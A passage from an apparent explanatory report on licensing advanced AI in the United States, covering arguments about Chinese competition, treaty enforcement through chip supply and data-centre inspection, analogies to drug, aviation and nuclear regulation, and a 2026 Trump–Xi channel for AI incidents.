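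Opponents also say that licensing would let China or less careful companies overtake the most responsible American developers. The Common Dreams article replies that countries can prevent this by treaty, as they did with nuclear weapons. It says a treaty is feasible because advanced chips come from a few factories and inspectors could look for large data centres. It also argues that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. The comparison is weaker for nuclear power because researchers still disagree about how much regulation raised construction costs. *Certified Safe* argues that security checks before training would make it harder for a foreign government to steal an American model, so some regulation could protect the country's lead.

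American licensing could keep a foreign company from selling an unapproved model in the United States, as the FDA does with unapproved foreign drugs. It could not easily stop people from downloading weights published abroad, or protect Americans from an attacker who uses those weights in another country. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump agreed to a channel for communicating about AI incidents but rejected broader cooperation, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."
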